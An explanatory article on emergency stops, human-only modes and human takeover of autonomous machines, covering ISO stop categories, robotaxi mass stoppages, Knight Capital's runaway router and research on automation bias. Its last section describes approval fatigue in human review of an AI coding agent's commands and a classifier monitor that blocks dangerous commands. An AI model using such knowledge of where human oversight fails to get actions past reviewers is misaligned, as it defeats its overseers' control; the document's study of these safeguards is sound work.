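# Stop-buttons and human-only control modes for autonomous systems

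## What are stop-buttons and human-only modes?

A stop-button is a control that lets a person, with one action, halt a system or bring it to a safe state, where it can remain without causing further harm. In a human-only mode, the system cannot act or decide by itself, and a person does all of the work. Both are meant to let people keep the power to halt a machine that runs without them or take decisions back from it. Whether people really have that power, and whether the law should require it, are open questions for factory equipment, cars, weapons and AI models.

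### Five powers over one robot

"Control" of a warehouse robot can mean many different things. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) gives the worked example of an autonomous mobile robot that carries racks of stock between storage and picking stations, day and night, on a floor it shares with workers. It travels at up to 2 metres per second. A laser scanner with a range of 25 metres sweeps the surroundings 30 times a second, a depth camera covers the area in front, and a neural network combines their data.

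Suppose a supervisor is in charge of this robot. The supervisor may, for example, have the power to approve each trip beforehand. The robot plans a route, sends it to a screen and waits for approval.

With a veto, the robot also sends its plan to the screen, but it sets off unless somebody cancels within, say, five seconds. The result is much the same as with approval while the supervisor is paying attention. If the supervisor is away, however, the robot drives anyway, whereas a robot that needs approval would stay parked.

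The supervisor, or anyone else close enough, may also be able to stop everything by pressing a red button. Whoever presses it doesn't need to judge the route or suggest a better one. Robots can also stop without anyone pressing a button. *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for driverless trucks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls a stop triggered by a bumper or other protective device a "protective stop". Such a stop may prevent an injury, but it does not give a person the power to stop the truck.

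Takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to a person during operation. For example, a worker can drive the HD-1500, a commercial robot, with a hand-held pendant. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes a three-position switch on the pendant that the worker must hold in the middle position for the robot to move. If the worker's hand goes limp or clenches in fright, the switch leaves that position and the robot stops.

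The fifth power is to switch the robot to a human-only mode, in which it does nothing by itself. A person also drives during a takeover, but the automation may still be running, ready to resume. In a human-only mode, it cannot resume until a person changes the setting. This mode also differs from a stop because work can continue under human control. The HD-1500 has a crude combination of a stop and human-only control for emergencies and for robots that are lost or stuck. According to *Operational Safety*, a chapter of the same manual, qualified staff may press the emergency stop, release the wheel brakes with a separate button and push the machine by hand.

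Not every autonomous machine has all five. Autoware's *Operation mode*, a documentation page for open-source self-driving software, separates direct control, in which a person uses the steering and pedals, from Autoware control, which has four modes: stop, autonomous, local and remote. Some vehicles do not support direct control. The software always treats these as being under Autoware control, so they can stop but have no mode that bypasses the software.

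A human-only decision, by contrast, is one that a rule reserves to people whatever mode the system is in. The gravest case is the use of nuclear weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2024 White House framework that bars US agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's decision to start or end nuclear weapons use. Related rules exist in civilian life. Khan, in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys American legislation on workplace technology and finds that keeping a human involved has become a core regulatory idea there. A warehouse could adopt a similar rule that no software may dismiss a worker for slow picking. Nothing in the robot would enforce that rule, and switching the robot to manual would not satisfy it.

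The definitions of human-only mode and human-only decision are working definitions with imprecise boundaries. ISO's "manual mode", a condition in which all operations are under an operator's control, comes close to a human-only mode. On a strict reading, though, a robot is not in a human-only mode if its bumper can halt it while a person drives. It seems more sensible to apply the definition to the robot's work and exclude automatic responses that can only stop it, since hardly anyone would want to disconnect the bumper to meet the definition.

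### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually classify these powers by the person's place in relation to a "loop". A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if no one can intervene in time. Approval therefore puts the supervisor in the loop, while the veto, the stop-button and the possibility of takeover put the supervisor on it. A human-only mode does not fit this scheme well. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, described something like it in 2020 Senate testimony that DiNapoli quotes, saying that sometimes "the human is the loop".

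The loop metaphor goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined all three positions for weapons. Its version of "out of the loop" covers machines that select targets and use force with no human input or interaction. The definition above is wider because it also covers a supervisor who has a working button but would press it too late. *Principles into Practice* adds a human "over the loop", who has strategic oversight without detailed control, and a human "beside the loop", who works with the system as a partner. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) examines the ethical assumptions behind these terms and behind another, "human-in-command".

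A machine's loop position can vary, as it does for the warehouse robot.

The simplest reason is that someone can change the setting. On Monday the robot enters a newly built aisle, and the supervisor approves every trip. By Thursday the trips have gone well, so the supervisor lets the robot run without approval and watches the screen.

Circumstances can also take the supervisor out of the loop without anyone changing a setting. If an abandoned pallet comes into the scanner's view at 25 metres, the robot needs 12.5 seconds to reach it at top speed, which is ample time for a person at a screen to notice and press stop. But if a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the robot covers that distance in half a second, and only the scanner and the brakes can help. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* argues more generally that the speed of information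 and decisions often rules out a suitable human intervention. Remote supervision makes this worse because network lag adds to the time a person needs to think.

Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process one counts as the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver who switches the system on and steers is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance. Likewise, a dispatcher who sends the robot on its morning round is in the loop for the round and on the loop for the steering. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, as going further and counting a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

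DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the loop metaphor and judge its systems by meaningful human control, roughly whether people have enough influence and understanding to be responsible for what a system does. One of his reasons, that the metaphor sets no minimum quality of supervision, seems hard to answer, because a supervisor who approves a route every nine seconds without reading it is still in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share the worry and want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. The three terms still work tolerably well as long as one names the action in question and the time available to intervene.

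### What autonomy and learning add

A bench drill also needs a stop-button, but an autonomous system differs because it acts between human inputs. ISO, for example, defines the automatic mode of a driverless truck as one that needs no operator intervention. A person beside the machine therefore cannot infer its next action from the last instruction anyone gave it.

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot went back to its programmed path and struck the worker. No one had given a command. The robot had been standing still, so the worker could easily have thought it had stopped, but it was only waiting for a condition to change.

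Learning adds a different difficulty because a system's behaviour may change after somebody has approved it. OSHA notes that advances in artificial intelligence allow robots to change their programming functions when sensor input changes, which can bring additional hazards. Learning can mean at least two things. A supplier may train a network once and freeze it before delivery. Its behaviour then stays fixed until the next update, although nobody has written it down as rules or seen it in every situation. Alternatively, the system may keep learning in service.

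Either way, approval becomes outdated when the system changes. If a safety engineer tests the robot in March and the supplier retrains its perception network in June, the March results are for a somewhat different machine. The workers' sense of when to press the button also becomes outdated, because it is based on months of watching what the robot normally does. A system that keeps learning may even learn from the stops themselves, unlike a simple machine such as a bench drill.

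### The emergency stop in machine safety

The stop-button comes from machine safety, where it has a precise definition. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, based their first common standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), on the European standard EN 418 (1992). The core definition has hardly changed since. In the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an emergency stop is a function meant to avert or reduce hazards to persons, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. It must "be initiated by a single human action".

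ISO distinguishes the emergency stop function from the emergency stop device, which is the button, rope or handle that a person operates, and from the equipment that carries out the command. That equipment normally has input, processing and output parts. If the processing part is broken, the machine still has an emergency stop device but no working emergency stop function.

The stop function must also be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without interfering with other protections such as the release of trapped people. Once triggered, it stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset must only permit a restart, not start the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) made the manual reset and a mechanical latch explicit requirements. It also required a design that lets the operator press the button without first having to consider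 the effects, a rule the 2015 edition keeps.

That last rule makes the designer, rather than the person at the button, responsible for weighing the consequences of a stop. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor should not have to wonder whether a sudden halt will topple a load, because the designer should already have chosen a way of stopping, or "stop category", that creates no new hazard. The rule is reasonable for a conveyor but much harder to meet for a system whose stopping is itself dangerous, and ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

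The 1996 edition of the ISO standard describes the emergency stop as a backup, and later editions describe it as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safeguards. It also doesn't count as protection against unexpected start-up. Pressing an emergency stop first might well have helped the worker cleaning the reflector, but the proper precaution was lockout, which means cutting the machine's energy supply and locking it off.

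### What decides whether such a control is worth having

The first question is whether the control works technically, meaning that the signal arrives, overrides everything else, and leaves the system in a safe state. An engineer can test this on the floor for the warehouse robot. It is less clear how to test an AI kill switch, a term for measures that throttle, suspend or shut down an AI model in service.

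A stop control that works may still fail if the person doesn't use it correctly and in time. The 1996 standard includes a diagram of an emergency stop as a sequence that begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. The button can't help before that moment, and good automation may even delay it. The human-factors specialist Endsley, quoted in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), calls this an automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to take over. However, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies failures of human oversight, finds that their causes are often outside the human's control, and warns against laws that make the human a scapegoat.

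In machine safety, more people may stop a robot than may drive it by hand. ISO wants the emergency stop within easy reach of the operator "and others who could need to actuate it", which on a warehouse floor means nearly everybody. Driving the robot by hand is for trained and authorised people. This difference makes sense where a needless stop wastes a few minutes of picking and a wrong manoeuvre can crush someone. It makes less sense for a system that a hospital or an army depends on, because if everybody could use the stop-button, an enemy or a vandal could use it too.

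## How is an emergency stop engineered, and when is stopping unsafe?

When a person presses an emergency stop, the machine stops in the way its designer chose in advance, mostly by selecting among the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The categories differ in whether and when power to the actuators is cut. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors and other actuators immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the drives slow the machine under control, then cuts it once the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop slows the machine the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

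Control Design, a trade magazine, gives examples of each category for the American standard NFPA 79, which uses the same categories. A fire calls for category 0. A cold-rolling mill uses category 1 because it holds sheet metal under high tension. A sudden loss of power would leave that tension in the sheet, which might then break, so the mill lowers the tension gradually before the power goes off. Category 2 suits a machine whose hydraulic oil has to keep circulating, or whose drive should be ready for a small "jog" movement.

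For an emergency stop, ISO allows categories 0 and 1 and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. The objection to category 2 is that the motors are still live, so a software fault or a stray command could move the machine again while somebody is reaching into it. Category 0 is the most drastic stop but not always the safest, as the rolling mill shows. Even a category 0 stop may have to leave some equipment powered. ISO mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place and could let it fly if they lost power along with the motor.

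ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines that it would not make safer. EU machinery law has a similar exemption for machines on which the device would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures that the risk calls for. ISO also exempts hand-held machines, presumably because a person holding a drill, for example, can let go of the trigger.

### The design rules and their reasons

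An emergency stop has priority in every operating mode because accidents often happen in unusual ones, such as cleaning or repair. When someone triggers it, only other protective functions, such as fire suppression, keep running.

The button latches, so it stays in after the person lets go. Otherwise the stop command would end on release, and the machine might start moving again while the person who pressed the button was helping a colleague. While the stop is in force, start commands have no effect on the halted operations.

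Resetting the emergency stop requires a person to release the same device that triggered it. This brings someone back to where the problem occurred, and the instructions should include inspecting the machine before the reset. After the reset, the machine still needs a separate start command before it runs. The worker cleaning the sensor in OSHA's accident report did not have this protection.

The stop should also not depend on the controller it is meant to stop. If the button only sends a request to the program that drives the robot, it won't work when that program freezes. Engineers therefore give the stop its own hardware, either plain relays or a separate safety controller. In the classic circuit, current through the button's closed contacts holds a relay closed, and the relay lets power through to the motors. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so the relay opens and the motors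 lose power. A cut cable has the same effect, so the most likely wiring fault stops the machine instead of disabling the button.

Independence is harder to achieve in a category 1 stop, because the ordinary drive does the braking. A common compromise is a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval, whether or not the drive has finished braking.

The stop also needs regular testing, because it is rarely used and a broken one looks the same as a working one. If failures occur at random at a rate λ and only tests at intervals of T reveal them, a fault lasts T/2 on average before it is found, so the stop is out of order about λT/2 of the time. For a relay that welds shut once in 50 years on average, yearly tests leave the stop broken about 1 percent of the time, and monthly tests less than 0.1 percent. After ten years without a test, the chance that the stop doesn't work is nearly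 one in five.

### Losing the link

If a machine with a remote stop receives no stop command, nobody may have sent one, or the radio link may have failed. The usual solution is to let the machine move only while it receives a signal that somebody or something has to keep renewing.

A dead-man's switch, such as the three-position switch on the HD-1500's pendant, stops the machine unless a person keeps holding it in position. A heartbeat signal monitors the link between the control station and the vehicle. The station sends a short message, say ten times a second, and the vehicle begins stopping on its own if half a second passes without one. A watchdog timer monitors the machine's own software. The control program must keep resetting a hardware countdown, and if the program hangs, the countdown runs out and the hardware cuts the power or restarts the computer.

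Watchdog timers and heartbeat monitors detect little besides a missing signal. A program can keep resetting its watchdog while it steers the vehicle into a wall, and a console can keep sending heartbeats with nobody at the desk. If the timeout is too short, every gap in radio coverage halts the vehicle, and if it is too long, the vehicle travels a long way out of contact before it stops.

A vehicle travels vt + v²/(2a) before it stops, where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Suppose it is moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a hazard appears, and 1.5 seconds pass while the picture reaches a remote supervisor, the supervisor reacts and the command travels back. That delay is optimistic for anyone not already watching. The vehicle covers 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes three seconds and another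 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres, for a total of 45 metres.

The delay accounts for half of that distance. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the remote stop comes too late, but an onboard system that starts braking after 0.2 seconds stops the vehicle in 25.5 metres. At twice the speed, the remotely stopped vehicle travels twice as far during the delay and four times as far while braking, 135 metres in all. At the original speed, a vehicle with a half-second heartbeat timeout would stop within 30 metres of the point where it lost the link. On these assumptions, the vehicle stops in less distance when the link fails than when a person stops it remotely over a working link.

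### When standing still is dangerous

These methods depend on the machine being safe once it is stationary. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a drone with rotors can hover only while its motors run, so a category 0 stop in flight would crash either one. Designers therefore usually program a drone to hover for a while, fly back to its starting point or land if it loses its link. Some aircraft also have a control that forcibly ends the flight, for cases where crashing in an empty field is better than flying on towards a crowd.

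Legged robots are an awkward case because they work near the people who may need to stop them. A legged robot balances by adjusting its joint motors many times a second, so when it loses power it falls, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop could let it crouch or sit down before losing power, but crouching needs the sensors, software and motors that may have failed. The rule that a stop should create no new hazard therefore conflicts with the rule that it should not depend on the controller. Standing still under power might often be the gentlest outcome, but that is a category 2 stop, which ISO does not accept as an emergency stop.

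For driverless cars, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The car might stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or, if it can't reach anywhere better, in its current lane. The UN's first global regulation for driverless systems uses a similar term, "mitigated risk condition". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the regulation to 24 June 2026. The software company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that some systems under the regulation rely on a person as a fallback. Such a system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and if nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

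A self-driving car can have trouble telling which stopped state carries the least risk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along. Pulling over is normally the better choice, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

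### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, although nobody had ordered them to stop.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the delays to a safety precaution. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the check "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

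A car that waits for confirmation is like the warehouse robot that needs approval for each trip. The robot can safely stay parked beside a storage rack, but waiting in the middle of an intersection has consequences of its own, and the car's designers had in effect chosen waiting as the default.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages during the December power outage. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, an average of about two stoppages per car. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the stoppage count includes only those of at least two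 minutes, and that people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand.

The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message the mayor sent Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, reports that a Fast Company review of public records found that one robotaxi had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

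Waymo could have paused sooner. One of its managers told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. When it did act, it directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This resembles a category 1 stop for a whole fleet, with an orderly sequence before the shutdown. The order matters, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the streets could therefore mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

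Observers disagree about the remedy. Waymo's is to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need the human check that became overloaded. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator quoted by Cyprus Mail, wants the government to regulate remote operations and make sure that they have a backup. More staff would probably have shortened the queue, but they would not help a car that has no connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also hit cellular networks. Cars therefore seem to need the ability to clear an intersection without help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

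California has since tightened its rules. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. This is something like a stop-button for that area, except that it orders the cars to leave rather than stop. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, and the rules also cover access to the vehicles' manual override (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

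Three days after those provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic following the Fourth of July fireworks in the city's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported. The cause was ordinary congestion, not a fleet-wide fault. Waiting in traffic drains the battery, and a car with an empty battery cannot leave when ordered to.

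The clearest case of a group of cars stopping at once occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Their doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out (GDN Online), and others were stranded for hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

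It is unclear whether the Wuhan cars did what their designers intended. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, which suggests that a protective function worked as designed. The Next Web says that the cars froze without activating any emergency protocol. Both accounts may be true if the cars were programmed to halt in the lane after a serious fault. That might be a tolerable last resort for one car with a broken sensor. But cars in a fleet share software, servers and networks, so a single fault can make a hundred of them halt in the same minute, which rarely happens with human drivers.

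ISO's standard for machines defines the "span of control" of an emergency stop as the section of machinery that the stop affects. It normally covers the whole machine, but the designer may divide it where stopping everything together would create additional hazards. A robotaxi company similarly needs to decide before an emergency whether a stop should affect one car, one district or the entire fleet.

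### Knight Capital and the missing stop

In financial trading, the opposite failure is better known, in which nobody stops a system that should be stopped. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and it eventually lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

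Knight's automated router split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in that code stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, so no one noticed that the function would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

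In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on that server. It kept sending child orders without stopping for 212 customer orders that needed only a limited number of shares. Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving the firm holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and having sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

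Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

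Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. In a factory, a person can press the emergency stop without first diagnosing the fault.

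Knight already shut down certain strategies of one trading group automatically when their losses passed a limit, but it had not applied this safeguard to the router. The router carried about 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Disconnecting it would have made customers wait, but that delay seems minor compared with the loss.

Knight broke the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which had been in force since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule relies mainly on automatic limits, which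 makes sense when a machine can send thousands of orders before a person has read the first warning.

The EU also requires something closer to a stop-button. Since January 2018, a regulation supplementing its MiFID II directive on financial markets has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It does not undo trades that have already been executed. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have lost much less money, but it would still have held a large portfolio of unwanted shares whose price could move against it, and somebody would have had to decide how to sell them.

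## Can a person take over from an automated system in time?

After a machine stops, somebody often has to finish its work by hand, but in a takeover that person has to start while the machine is still running. A worker who presses an emergency stop only needs to notice that something is wrong. A driver or pilot who takes over must also know what the machine was doing, decide what to do next and have the skill to do it, sometimes within seconds. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why this is so hard.

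### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and usually must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. After years of only watching a screen, an expert may control the process like a beginner. If the readings swing after a takeover, this operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

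Operators also lose knowledge of how a plant behaves, because they learn it by running the plant and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that knowledge.

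Monitoring an automated system does not keep people ready to take over. Experiments on vigilance around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people stop being effective after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster and from more data than a person could.

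When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But the operator has had little practice and suddenly has a great deal to do. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how often takeovers fail. Later research has tested parts of the argument.

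### Losing track of the machine

In human-factors research, Endsley's widely used definition of "situation awareness" is perceiving what is around you, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. A driver reading a phone in a self-driving car loses all three. Someone who watches the road without steering may still see the lorry ahead, but may not have thought about where to go if it brakes.

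Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in a different mode from the one it is in. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but if the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, entering "33" set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast.

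Mode confusion matters less for an emergency stop than for a takeover, because the stop button has to work the same way in every mode. A person who takes over needs to know which functions the system is still running and which they now have to perform themselves.

### How long drivers take

Driving has produced the most data on takeovers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car was driving itself when a warning or a hazard required the driver to take over, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies yielded 520 mean times, which averaged 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) covers 82 metres in that time.

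Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average than drivers who were not. In a few studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a warning by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Drivers were also one second faster at their second takeover in an experiment than at their first. This is worrying because months may pass between takeovers on real roads.

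Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more when the mean was longer (a correlation of 0.82), and they say that their results cannot establish how much warning is safe. The reported means leave out drivers who never reacted, and only five of the studies used a real car. A quick takeover may also be a poor one, since some experiments recorded violent braking or steering when time was short. The mean of 2.72 seconds is therefore best read as the time a volunteer in a simulator needs to start using the controls, and it may take longer to become fully aware of the traffic again.

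### Deferring to the machine

A person with enough time may still fail to intervene because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The person may act on a wrong recommendation, or do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Automation bias may have contributed to the 2003 accidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

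In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

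Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted them about half the time. If they rarely switched when it agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more deferential than none. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most.

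Switching answers is an imperfect measure of bias, however, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer on good advice. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help. When the advice supposedly came from a well-tested source, they followed a human analyst more often than an AI system. Some of what looks like automation bias may just be deference to anyone who seems to know better.

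### Does adding a person improve a good machine?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did the same task. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' results.

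The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both effects, using the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
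|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Those who could barely recognise a fake review overruled the AI at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which gives reason to doubt that a better display will fix human oversight.

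A good machine may still need a supervisor. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is a different job from leaving routine decisions alone and stepping in only when something looks badly wrong. The experiments also mostly measured ordinary accuracy, error or quality, while a supervisor may be worth having to prevent one rare disaster that would hardly affect an average. The meta-analysis does undermine the assumption that a human check on every decision must make a system safer.

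People can also trust a machine too little. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They still made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

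### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and can run commands on its user's computer. With manual review, it asks the user to approve individual actions. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, discusses an earlier figure of 93 percent and doubts that such approval is a meaningful safeguard. People see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem usually called "approval fatigue".

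An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of this than the approval rate alone, because nearly all the commands behind that rate may have been harmless. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

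Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both checks would have raised the total to 943, but with all those interruptions.

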